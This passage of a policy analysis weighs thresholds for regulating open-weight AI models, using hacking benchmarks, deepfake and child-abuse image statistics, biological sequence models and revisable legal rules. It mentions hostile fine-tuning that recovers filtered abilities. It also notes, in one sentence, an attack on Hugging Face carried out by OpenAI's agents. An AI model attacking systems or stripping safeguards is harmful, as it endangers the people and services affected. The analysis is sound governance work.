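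Old weights also can't contain the answers to questions written after the model's training ended. For example, a model published in 2025 can't have learned about a browser flaw discovered in 2026, so new flaws are a clean test as long as the model can't look up the solution online.

Retesting would let evaluators separate the two problems of time that make a cutoff unreliable. The table uses invented scores on the same test.

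| | Tools from 2025 | Tools from 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model from 2025 | 20% | 35% |
| Open-weight model from 2028 | 50% | 70% |

The old model's score rose from 20% to 35% after release, with the same weights but different tools. The new model scores 50% with the old tools, compared with 20% for the old model. A regulator who saw only the scores at release, 20% and 70%, couldn't tell how much of the increase also applied to models that people had already downloaded.

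To fill in the table, evaluators need to recreate the old test. Lee and Brumley planned for this by fixing the versions of the operating system, the browser engine and the other software that ExploitBench uses. Otherwise, an attack that works today might fail in a few years because an unrelated component had changed.

Published studies that retest old open weights with later tools are hard to find, so there is no good figure for how far scores rise. The closest evidence comes from testing the same closed model with different tools at about the same time. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 with standard tools took control of a program's next step on one flaw but couldn't run code of its choice. With OpenAI's own command-line tool, it could run that code, but only on the same flaw. The difference was much larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software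 (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*) and 99.9% with OpenAI's.

Tools can add almost nothing or more than a third of the possible score, depending on the test. Neither case shows how much several years of better tools would improve an old model's performance. Until evaluators measure this, a cutoff for open-weight models needs a margin whose size nobody can calculate with confidence.

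### Absolute and relative cutoffs

A regulator can set a relative cutoff instead of a fixed score, for example by reviewing every open-weight model that is less than six months behind the best closed model. AISI has estimated this lag for hacking. The number in a relative cutoff never needs updating, and evaluators can replace saturated tests as long as they give both models the same tests.

But a relative cutoff permits different capabilities every year. Suppose the best closed model can complete 80-hour hacking tasks and the horizon doubles every 4.7 months. A model six months behind would have a horizon of about 33 hours, so the rule would exempt any model with a shorter one. Models that could often complete the 20-hour attack on AISI and CAISI's simulated company network would escape review because better models existed. If progress stopped, harmless models would come under review as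 they caught up.

An absolute cutoff describes a harm that the model makes feasible. The harm condition in Executive Order 14110 was an absolute cutoff, and companies' safety frameworks use similar ones. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes thresholds at which a system could enable serious harm unless the developer adds safeguards. The description of the harm can stay the same for years while evaluators change the tests they use to check whether a model meets it.

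Saturation is less of a problem when a test checks whether a model has reached a fixed level of ability than when it ranks models. AISI expects that simulated networks without defences will soon stop distinguishing between the strongest models. A test on such a network could still show whether a new open-weight model can break into a poorly defended company, even if every leading closed model passes. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* says that saturated benchmarks in general can still confirm that a model has reached a given level and help compare smaller models. A saturated test stops being useful only if the harm in question requires more ability than its hardest tasks do.

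An absolute cutoff requires someone to decide when a harm has become feasible, and developers may dispute that decision more easily than a number. Feasibility also depends on defences, so a model that could break into many companies in 2026 might be harmless once they had fixed their systems. An absolute cutoff is still better for deciding whether to release weights, because the danger to a hospital with old equipment depends on what an attacker can do with the model, not on how far it trails the leader. A relative measure is more useful for deciding which models to test first and for warning defenders how soon an ability seen in a closed model is likely to become available for download.

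## Whether models outside the dual-use definition should be covered

Fake sexual images of real people are among the best-documented harms from open-weight models. The models that make them never clearly fell within the category that Executive Order 14110 created, and in part 8c of its request, NTIA asked whether officials should look at such models too.

A model had to meet every condition in the order's definition to count as a dual-use foundation model. NTIA treated models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as outside the definition. The table applies the conditions to four kinds of open-weight model. The biological example is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a research nonprofit, trained on the DNA of many species.

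| Condition | Image generator (Stable Diffusion, Flux) | Biological model (Evo 2) | Small distilled language model (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B) | Narrow derivative (an add-on for depicting one person) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad training data | Yes | Doubtful, because it learned only from DNA | Yes | No |
| At least tens of billions of parameters | No for the first Stable Diffusion (about 1 billion), borderline for Flux (12 billion) | Yes for the largest version (40 billion) | No (7 billion) | No |
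| Useful in a wide range of contexts | Arguable | No | Yes | No |
| Strong at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety | Doubtful for sexual images | Possible | Possible | Doubtful for sexual images |

Size alone excludes the small language model. The largest version of Evo 2 is big enough, but its narrow purpose excludes it. A bigger image generator would still have trouble meeting the last condition, since the order's examples are weapons, cyberattacks and evading human control. The derivative fails almost every condition if a regulator looks at the add-on by itself. But a language model with 100 billion parameters that someone fine-tunes for hacking would probably still meet the whole definition.

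### Image generators

A text-to-image model learns by removing noise that its developers have added to captioned pictures, until it can turn pure noise into a picture that fits a written request. Stable Diffusion's developers reported that training the first version, released in 2022, took about 150,000 hours on A100 chips. If the chips ran at 40% of full speed, the training used 6.7 × 10^22 operations, which is below even the EU's threshold for counting a model as general-purpose.

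People who adapt these models usually train a small add-on and leave the original weights alone. The technique is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For a block of weights W with d rows and d columns, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + B × A

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. Only B and A change during training. If d is 3,072 and r is 16, the block contains about 9.4 million numbers and the add-on about 98,000, or 1% as many.

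According to guides cited in *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a consumer computer can train an add-on to reproduce a person's likeness in about 15 minutes, from as few as 20 images. Even an A100 at full speed would perform only 2.8 × 10^17 operations in that time, about a 360-millionth of the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. A compute threshold low enough to cover such add-ons would also cover almost everyone who trains a model.

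Hawkins and colleagues collected the public descriptions of every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. By the end of 2024, there were 34,439 such models, with 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not run any of the models, so their figures count models rather than the images people made with them. The tags are also weak evidence of how people use the models. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but Civitai prohibited suggestive images of real people, so uploaders had a reason not to advertise that use.

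In a second part of the study, the researchers hand-labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 were made to depict an identifiable person, and 96% of those depicted women. None of the descriptions suggested that the person had consented. Not all the targets were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, when the company Black Forest Labs released Flux. By December, 44.3% of new Flux add-ons on Civitai were made to depict real people. Some uploaders may have switched from Stable Diffusion, but total uploads of celebrity models rose, which suggests that a better base model can add to a harm even after older ones have spread too widely to be withdrawn.

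Child sexual abuse images are a separate and graver problem. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK organisation with legal permission to examine this material, found 6,310 illegal AI-generated still images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

The trend is less steady than that comparison suggests. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) gives a total of 8,029 illegal AI-generated images and videos for 2025, including 3,443 videos, compared with 13 videos in 2024. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the total rose by 14%. These figures imply about 7,000 still images in 2024 and 4,600 in 2025, so the number of stills fell by about a third before it rose again. The counts depend on what analysts happen to find, and one large discovery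 can change them a lot. The increase in videos is harder to explain that way and probably reflects better video models.

IWF does not report what share of the material came from open-weight models. Its evidence on open-weight use comes from offenders' forums, where its analysts see people advise against cloud services for fear of being traced. Some forums ban members who use these services. On one forum in December 2025, the analysts found 202 fine-tuned models, including some that imitate known victims. Casper and colleagues also describe modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for this crime, but they rely partly on IWF's earlier work and on Hawkins and colleagues, so their statement adds little independent support.

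Children's own reports are rising too. A UK service that helps under-18s remove sexual images of themselves received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Analysts confirmed that the material in 268 of the 2026 reports was illegal, but they relied on the child's belief that it was fake. The figures also don't show which tools, if any, were used.

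### Biological models

No public record shows an attack that used a biological design model, so the evidence here is about the harm these models could cause. To address that risk, Executive Order 14110 set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, a thousandth of the general threshold.

The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual estimate, training it took 2.2 × 10^24 operations, or 22 times the biological threshold of 10^23. The same estimate puts a version with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.4 trillion letters, almost exactly at the biological threshold, and neither version would have reached the general threshold.

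The lower threshold also has gaps. Because of the word "primarily", the general threshold would apply if a developer mixed the DNA with a larger amount of ordinary text, even if the model learned just as much biology. Many useful biological tools also need little compute. AlphaFold 2, whose predictions of protein shapes earned two of its developers a share of a Nobel Prize, has fewer than 100 million parameters. Nobody could guess its scientific importance from its size, and the same must be true of a dangerous tool in the same field.

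RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 leading tools individually in their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025). They scored each tool on how far its abilities could help with misuse and how easily people can obtain and use it. They put 13 tools in the group most in need of action, and most of those were fully open. The scores are expert judgements, so they are more useful for deciding which tools to test first than for estimating the chance of an attack.

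Developers of biological models can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, then further trained the published model on the kind of data that had been excluded. Its predictions improved on material not used in training. On one test of an ability relevant to misuse, it scored 0.6, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

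This is a partial recovery of a weak ability, but it is less reassuring than the results for language models, where filtering withstood thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues found that filtering holds up less well for niche topics than for whole scientific fields. This may explain the difference, because a biological model has to learn biology, so its developers can only filter out niche topics within it.

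### Small language models

The parameter floor is based on the assumption that dangerous abilities would stay in large models. In March 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, scored 67.6% on the multiple-choice test MMLU. In April 2024, 25 months later, Microsoft's open-weight Phi-3-mini scored 68.8% with 3.8 billion parameters, about one-eighteenth as many. At that rate, an ability that first requires 70 billion parameters would require fewer than 10 billion, NTIA's threshold, about 17 months later.

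Microsoft trained Phi-3-mini on material selected and written to teach reasoning, and acknowledged that a model this small can't store much factual knowledge. MMLU may therefore make the two models look more alike than they are. This matters for risk because small models should catch up sooner on tasks that need a practised skill, such as writing a persuasive email, than on tasks that need obscure facts, although access to the web would reduce that difference.

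There is much less evidence of actual harm from small language models than from image generators, though few cases involving the language models would come to light because criminals can run them privately. How quickly small models catch up with larger ones shows that a size limit will fail to contain an ability, but it doesn't show that the ability is dangerous.

### How wide to go

People who want a wider scope can point to harm that has already happened. By the end of 2024, Civitai users had downloaded celebrity models almost 15 million times, and every one of those models was far below any compute threshold in force. Regulators who looked only at the largest models to prepare for possible catastrophes would have missed this harm, which had thousands of identifiable victims. The definition's requirement that a model be useful in a wide range of contexts is also hard to defend on security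 grounds, because an attacker needs a tool for only one job.

The problem with covering harmful models outside the dual-use definition is that the rule would also cover many harmless ones. If a regulator had required a safety review of all 15,349 image models that Hawkins and colleagues labelled, about 13,300 of the reviews would have been of models that were not for depicting a real person. That is more than six other models for every deepfake model, in a sample that already leaves out models that hardly anyone downloads. If each review had cost $460, the estimated cost of ten attempts at AISI's simulated network with GLM-5.2, the total would have been about $7 million. Many of those paying would have been hobbyists who had spent a few dollars on training.

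The loss to research could be larger than the cost of the tests. A university group might keep a protein model private if publishing it meant hiring a lawyer, and other groups would then have to repeat the work. Chilson and Whitehair (2024) describe a small case from their employer, the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)*. The institute was building tools on the open-weight Mixtral 8x7B because the low cost allowed more experiments and because it did not want to depend on AI companies whose policies it might criticise.

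These arguments are strong reasons not to put small models under the same duties as the largest ones. They are much weaker against a narrow duty, such as requiring a site to remove a model built to depict a named woman without her consent, because few researchers would lose anything if it were removed.

### Regulating uses instead of models

Chilson and Whitehair reject the idea of deciding which models to cover. They argue that every risk NTIA listed comes from somebody's use of a model, and that a general-purpose tool has too many uses for a regulator to predict, so rules about models will be guesses. They think the law should respond only to concrete harm, punish whoever caused it, and treat open-weight and closed models alike.

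They compare AI with electricity. Rules for power stations cover the dangers of generating power, while separate laws for buildings, appliances and car chargers cover the dangers of using it, such as fires from bad wiring. Similarly, a lender who uses a model to discriminate by race is already breaking the law.

Their comment also gives one of the better answers to NTIA's question about plans that will stay useful. Models change every few months, but fraud, physical injury and property damage have been legal wrongs for centuries, and a law against fraud doesn't need a new numerical threshold when the next model comes out.

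This protects the law from threshold drift, but it works only if offenders can be punished. Someone weighing a crime compares the gain with the expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the size of the penalty. A fraudster who stands to gain $10,000 and has a 5% chance of paying $100,000 faces an expected penalty of $5,000, so the law doesn't deter him. The offenders in the forums IWF reported on choose offline models because they are less likely to be caught using them. No penalty would be adequate for a biological attack that killed thousands of people.

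The comparison with electricity supports Chilson and Whitehair's argument less than they suggest. Their list of controls on electrical harm includes licences for electricians and product recalls, which both work before anyone gets hurt, and nobody can recall an open-weight model. They also expect competition and reputation to discipline developers. That may work when a bad product harms the customer, but a woman shown in a fake sexual image is not the developer's customer.

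Chilson and Whitehair also object on constitutional grounds. In *Bernstein v. US Department of State* (1996), a federal district court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code as speech, and they argue that model weights deserve the same protection. The comparison is uncertain because people write source code and read it to understand ideas, while an automated process produces weights, which mean almost nothing to a reader. If courts accepted the comparison, a US rule against publishing certain weights would be much harder to defend in court than a rule about how people use them.

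The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, takes a related position but doesn't propose a system of liability. It argues that open models are not inherently more dangerous than equally powerful closed ones, and that government favouring one type is currently a greater risk than open models are. Its main example is unreliable because Cato blames Anthropic's Claude for the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents carried out. Cato also cites a January 2026 study in which open models reached more than 90% of closed models' performance. It presents this as a benefit to users, but attackers would benefit equally.

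Existing law on conduct also has gaps. As of March 2026, IWF had found no US federal law that explicitly criminalised models built to generate child sexual abuse images. A US district court had also ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of such AI-generated images, though not their production.

The UK has taken a position between regulating models and regulating uses. Its government proposed an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a generator of child sexual abuse images, and Free Press Journal reports that adapting or distributing such a model is now illegal. The offence depends on a model's purpose rather than its size, so it can cover a 100-megabyte add-on without necessarily covering a general image generator with billions of parameters.

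### Remedies for each kind of harm

The scope could be widened without lengthening the dual-use definition. The table compares five remedies by the harms they could address.

| Remedy | Abusive images | Biological misuse | Fraud and hacking with small language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compute threshold for the field | Large new base models, but no add-ons | Large sequence models, but not small design tools | Very little |
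| A list of named tools | Well-known base models | The tools that experts consider most dangerous | Very little, because new versions appear too fast |
| Controls on dangerous data | Some, if base models never learn sexual content | Potentially a lot, where the data are scarce | Little, because defenders need the same knowledge |
| Duties on hosting sites | Most public copies | Public copies of listed tools | Popular copies that people have tuned for crime |
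| Bans on conduct | Makers and distributors whom police can identify | Preparations that police discover in time | Offenders whom police can identify |

Lists suit biology best because it has few enough leading tools for experts to examine. The lists need regular revision, and publishing one would show attackers where to look. A regulator could keep the detailed ratings confidential and share them privately with developers, but this would make the ratings harder to challenge.

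How well data controls work depends on who else has the data. If dangerous biological results exist in only a few laboratories, limiting access to them would hinder both the original developer and anyone who later tried to fine-tune the model. Once the results are in public databases, the control mostly burdens honest developers. Data controls are harder to make work for image generators. IWF explains that a generator can combine concepts it learned separately, so removing illegal images from the training data isn't enough. Even if a developer left out all sexual content, someone else could add it back by fine-tuning.

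Developers could also test whether a base model produces abusive images without any modification before they release it. Such tests risk breaking the laws that ban the images, and IWF welcomes a UK plan to let designated bodies carry them out. The tests would catch careless releases, but they would provide little evidence about what the model could do with a new add-on.

Hosting sites are well placed to act against public add-ons because a small number of people upload most of them. Hawkins and colleagues found that 2,804 users had uploaded the 34,439 celebrity models. About half of those users had uploaded only one model each, so the other half had uploaded 96% of the models, including one person who had uploaded 975. Civitai also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse images, which suggests that sites can enforce a clear rule when they choose to.

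Offenders can move to another site when one acts. In May 2025, Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies. In July, the news site 404 Media found that users had put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted. Others may have gone to places where nobody is counting, but a site that is harder to find should have fewer casual users. Duties on hosting sites will do little about dark web forums, where people share files privately and already expect the police to be looking for them.

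From 2 December 2026, an amendment to the EU AI Act will ban AI-generated child sexual abuse material and AI-generated intimate images of people who have not consented. The ban has no minimum model size, so it won't become outdated as smaller models improve. It should have the most effect on companies that sell "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into nude ones, because these companies have customers, payment accounts and something to lose. The ban is much harder to enforce against an anonymous person with a downloaded model.

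Banning the conduct and placing duties on hosting sites would cover more of the known harm from abusive images than any change to the definition. For biology, waiting for misuse is unacceptable if the worst case is an epidemic. A reviewed list of tools looks better there than a compute threshold alone. The case for new coverage is weakest for small language models. A regulator could test the few that perform unusually well at a dangerous task and leave the rest alone.

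Supporters of a wider scope should become less confident if hosting bans and prosecutions cut the number of abusive images while new base models kept coming out. That would suggest the law can control the harm without regulating the models. In biology, they should reconsider if trials found that the highest-rated tools helped trained people no more than older software did.

Opponents of coverage should reconsider if, for example, abusive images kept increasing after the EU ban and police could trace most of them to newly released open-weight models. A trial in which a small biological tool clearly helped people with a step that had been holding them back would be even stronger evidence, because conduct laws are least useful against biological misuse. The IWF could help with the first test by recording, where possible, which model produced each image. Its analysts can sometimes read the names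 of the model and the add-on in the image's metadata, though offenders often remove it.

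## Combining measures and revising them

Every measure misses something, so a regulator could use several and plan from the start to replace them. Bommasani and colleagues recommend roughly this in their report for California.

### Four kinds of threshold

Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds by what the number describes, and they find an example of each kind in existing law.

| What the number describes | Possible measure for AI | Similar rule in another field | When a developer knows it |
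|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Employees or revenue | US firms with ten or fewer employees keep fewer injury records | Before training |
| The cost | Training compute | Plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year need a permit | Roughly, before training |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | After training |
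| The impact | Commercial users | Online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties | After release |

Bommasani and colleagues advise starting from the purpose of the rule. A rule meant to spare start-ups can use company size, while one meant to limit misuse should test for the ability that could be misused. A regulator then has to ask when the measurement will be available, whether people agree on how to make it, and whether outsiders can check it. They cite research on an earlier New York AI law to warn that a rule may achieve little if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them.

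Timing is a particular problem for open weights. A developer can't follow a rule about training data if it learns only after release that the rule applies. If an open-weight model crosses an impact threshold, its developer can't add a safeguard to the copies people already have.

Bommasani and colleagues argue against using compute alone. Besides threshold drift, inference scaling and distillation, they point out that models for different kinds of data need vastly different amounts of compute, and that compute doesn't reflect how widely people adopt a model. They think compute thresholds, if regulators use them at all, work best as an easy-to-apply initial filter.

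### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating companies instead of models. The rules would apply to the largest AI developers, identified by a measure such as yearly spending on AI research and development. They could cover how a company protects its models from theft and uses them internally, which a test of one model doesn't show. They would also need less revision when training methods change.

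This approach suits closed models better than open-weight ones. Once the weights are public, the danger depends largely on what other people do with them, and a small company's weights can be as dangerous as a large company's. Bommasani and colleagues give DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with a large influence, and note that OpenAI and Anthropic may also look small by headcount. A headcount threshold could also cover a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. A threshold based on AI spending would avoid that mistake, but would still miss small developers of powerful models.

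California's SB 53 combines compute and revenue thresholds. Its heavier duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York adopted the same revenue figure when it amended the RAISE Act in 2026. A revenue threshold works poorly for open-weight models, because a developer that gives its main product away may earn little from it.

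### Requiring both conditions or either

How a rule combines its conditions matters as much as which conditions it uses. California imposes its heavier duties only when both compute and revenue are high, and Executive Order 14110 required a model to meet every part of its definition. A rule could instead cover any model that meets at least one condition.

Suppose 20 out of 1,000 models are dangerous. A compute filter catches 60% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones. A capability test catches 80% and wrongly flags 10%. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two measures err independently.

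| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged | Models to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | 48%, or about 10 of 20 | 2%, or about 20 of 980 | 208 |
| Either condition | 92%, or about 18 of 20 | 28%, or about 274 of 980 | 792 |

If compute is used as a filter before the test, a model is flagged only when it meets both conditions. This requires few tests and produces few false alarms, but it misses half the dangerous models. Because nobody can recall open weights after release, flagging models that meet either condition looks better for deciding which ones deserve a closer look, though it would be a poor way to decide which ones to ban.

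### The European design

The EU AI Act uses an either-or rule but doesn't require officials to test everything. Besides the models that its compute presumption covers, the European Commission can designate others, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for the decision:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
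- the training compute, or related figures such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, including special ones such as biological sequences
- test results, including how autonomous the model is, how well it adapts to new tasks and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, with the presumption based on business users
- the number of registered end users

Designation could cover a model like DeepSeek-V3, which the compute presumption misses. It probably couldn't cover Evo 2, even though the criteria for designation mention biological sequences, because the Act allows designation only for general-purpose models.

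The annex doesn't weight the criteria. None of them covers what a release would add to the models already available, and the mention of adaptability only partly covers what others could do by modifying the model's weights. The Commission could consider both under the heading of capabilities, but a developer can't tell in advance whether it will. A designated developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

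### A framework from a developer of open models

Concordia AI and Z.ai designed their November 2026 framework for open-weight models in particular. Tse and colleagues ask developers to judge four things together:

- *Deployment environment* is where and how people run the model, and what oversight exists there.
- *Threat source* is whoever or whatever could trigger the harm, such as criminals, careless users or a failure in a larger system.
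- *Enabling capability* is the set of abilities that make the harm possible, judged by what a well-resourced group could get out of the weights.
- *Societal resilience* is how well society can withstand the harm and recover.

The environment, the threat source and capability determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much of that risk society can absorb. A model crosses a threshold when the risk exceeds what society can absorb. Together, the four dimensions cover more of the earlier sum than any single proxy does. The environment and the threat source affect how likely an attempt is, capability affects whether it succeeds, and resilience affects both success and severity.

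If a risk measure includes resilience, the same model could be too dangerous to publish this year and acceptable in three years, once defences have improved. But Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", and published weights reach every society at once. A developer that judged by the defences of a rich country would underestimate the danger to a hospital in a poor one.

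The judgement puts a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights, provided the remaining risk is acceptable even if others strip the model's safeguards or fine-tune it for harm. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages. In the red zone, it suspends the release. If a published model later moves into the red zone, Tse and colleagues accept that only others, such as hosting sites, can still act.

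The yellow zone can only be temporary for a model that the developer intends to publish, because publishing the weights ends the restrictions on access. Tse and colleagues use Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as their example. After security partners ran early tests, Z.ai widened access and offered the model through an API. It published the full weights after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations. This account relies on Z.ai's release statement and doesn't specify which zone the model was in or what result would have stopped publication.

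Developers should also retest the affected parts of a model after a material change in its training data, later training, architecture, tools and agent abilities, or form of release, so that they don't rely on tests of an earlier version. But these examples are mostly changes the developer makes. A better tool or a dangerous fine-tuned copy from someone else might not trigger a retest, although Tse and colleagues recommend monitoring public derivatives and reviewing thresholds as abilities grow.

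Three of the framework's eight contributors work at Z.ai. They know the practical problems of publishing weights, and their company has an interest in being able to keep publishing them. The framework sets no numerical cutoffs and takes its red lines from a companion document. Two careful reviewers could therefore put the same model in different zones, and outsiders would have no clear way to show either was wrong.

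One company can still freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, a problem that *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) had already described. The paper proposes making a model's openness depend on credible evidence that its developer can manage the risks, with the burden of proof on the developer. Without shared cutoffs, however, each developer still decides what counts as enough evidence.

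### One model under every measure

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, so people have had more than a year to use and modify it. The model has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training took 2.1 million H100 hours. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed,

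C ≈ 2.1 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^24

The chips are twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which would give 6.0 × 10^24 operations. Both figures are estimates, since they assume a number format and that the chips ran at 40% of their top speed. The chips would have had to run at about 67% of their top 8-bit speed to reach 10^25 operations, which is unlikely. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the training run cost about $3.8 million.

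The model was therefore well above the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model but probably below the one for systemic risk. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect three days before its release. Executive Order 14110 was no longer in force in the United States. The model would have met the order's parameter floor but not its reporting threshold.

On general ability, gpt-oss-120b scored lower than at least two other open-weight models. It scored 58 in Artificial Analysis' *Analysis of OpenAI's gpt-oss models* (2025). DeepSeek's updated R1 scored 59 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B scored 64, according to figures from the same company quoted by Willison (2025).

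The release did add a model that needs less hardware than R1, an advantage these scores don't measure. The *gpt-oss-120b* weights take up 60.8 gigabytes and fit on a single 80-gigabyte chip. R1 has 671 billion parameters and would take up about 350 gigabytes if compressed to the same degree, so it would need at least five such chips. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* model page, users can also fine-tune the model on one H100 server. Someone who could rent only one chip gained more from the release than the comparison with R1 suggests.

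The table compares the release with the situation in late 2026. The added risk in late 2026 is an estimate of what the model would add if OpenAI published it now for the first time.

| Measure | August 2025 | Late 2026 | Change | Effect on a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3 to 6 × 10^24 (estimate) | The same | Fixed | None, because it is below 10^25 and 10^26 |
| Legal thresholds | Probably below the EU's 10^25, with no US threshold in force | Also below California's 10^26 | The law changed | None |
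| Developer's revenue | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Same side of the line | A purely company-based rule would have covered the release |
| Dangerous capability | About level with o3 or below it, after OpenAI's hostile fine-tuning | No published retest with current tools | Unknown | A worse result could have stopped the release |
| Added risk | Slight in biology, by OpenAI's account | Probably close to none (estimate) | Fell | Supported release in 2025 and would do so more strongly now |
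| Downloads | None before release | 37.8 million by May, perhaps 55 to 60 million by mid-November (estimate) | Rose | Could support an EU designation or a retest |
| Derived models | None before release | No separate count from Lambert and Brand | Rose by an unknown amount | Would show where to look for dangerous versions |

The estimate for mid-November assumes 3 to 4 million downloads a month, in line with the 3.2 million the newsletter Interconnects reported for one month. By 23 May 2026, the model had more than six times as many downloads as the next most popular model of similar size, according to Lambert and Brand. People were also still using it through hosts in July, when it processed 36% as many tokens a day on OpenRouter as Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer closed model, according to the investor Tunguz (2026).

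Only the capability test and the comparison with other models could have informed the decision to publish. OpenAI knew the training compute earlier, but it was probably too low to trigger the EU's duties for models with systemic risk, and no US threshold was in force. Although the compute figure is fixed, the capability it implies changes as training becomes more efficient. Ho and colleagues' middle estimate is a sixfold efficiency gain a year. At that rate, a developer in November 2026 could train an equally capable model with about a ninth of the compute, or 3 to 6 × 10^23 operations.

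The model's reach might have changed its legal status, but only later. The EU's presumption about reach requires 10,000 registered business users, so one download in every 3,780 would have been enough by May if each came from a different EU business. Nobody can count those businesses from public figures, and it isn't clear that people who download weights would qualify as registered users.

### What combining costs

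By late 2026, gpt-oss-120b would be near the top of a regulator's list ranked by downloads but near the bottom of one ranked by added risk, because people can download stronger models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

Both rankings are useful if officials decide in advance what each is for. A widely used model is worth retesting, because a warning about it would reach many people. If the model adds little risk, that is a reason not to spend much effort removing it from hosting sites. Without an agreed order of priority, a developer who wants to publish and an official who wants to stop the release could each cite whichever measure supports their position.

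Someone has to set that order, so combining measures gives officials more discretion. That discretion helps when a dangerous model falls just below a compute threshold, but it also makes decisions harder to predict and gives companies more to lobby about. Publishing the reasons for each decision would help, because developers could compare their models with earlier cases.

This uncertainty affects small developers most. A university group can work out its training compute before it starts, but it can't predict a judgement that combines seven criteria or four dimensions. A large company can hire lawyers and wait. A regulator could reduce the problem with a safe harbour, meaning a published description of models that it promises to leave alone. It might cover models that score below a set level on a hacking test and have no special training in biology. Small developers would have to be able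 to afford the tests, or the safe harbour would mostly protect large companies, which need it less.

Each additional step also takes time. AISI and CAISI produced a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 within a week of its release, and Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks. But the results of the trial with novices came out about six months after it ended. If a regulator required such a trial before every release, another developer might publish an equally capable model before the results arrived. Slow studies are more useful for setting cutoffs that later models must meet.

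### Ways to revise a rule

With a fixed review date, developers know when a rule might change. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, though the legislature has to make any change. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, schedules its general review for August 2029 and every four years after that. A four-year cycle is too slow for a compute threshold. If the compute needed for the same ability falls threefold a year, it falls 81-fold in four years, and if it falls sixfold a year, it falls almost 1,300-fold.

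Automatic adjustment doesn't depend on anyone remembering to act. A law could lower its threshold by a formula such as

T = T₀ / g^t

where T₀ is the original threshold, g is the assumed yearly efficiency gain and t is the number of years. With g set at 6, a threshold of 10^25 would fall to 2.8 × 10^23 after two years. If the true gain were 3, this would be four times too low and would catch many harmless models. If it were 16, the threshold would be seven times too high. Developers could plan around the formula, but the error would keep growing until somebody corrected g.

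A formula can also use new data as it arrives. Lambert and Brand update the baseline of their adoption metric every quarter, so they don't have to guess how fast downloads will grow. In a legal rule, the drawback is that a model's status could change because of what other developers did.

Delegated power lets an official or agency change a number without a new law. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can amend the compute threshold, add benchmarks and revise Annex XIII. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. This is the most flexible of the arrangements because it covers the metrics as well as their values. But the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations was still in force in September 2026, about two years after the Act became law. Even if the compute needed to reach a given ability fell only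 threefold a year, it would by then have been about a tenth of what it was two years earlier. Delegated power may go unused, and it can also be revoked, as the US Secretary of Commerce's was when President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110.

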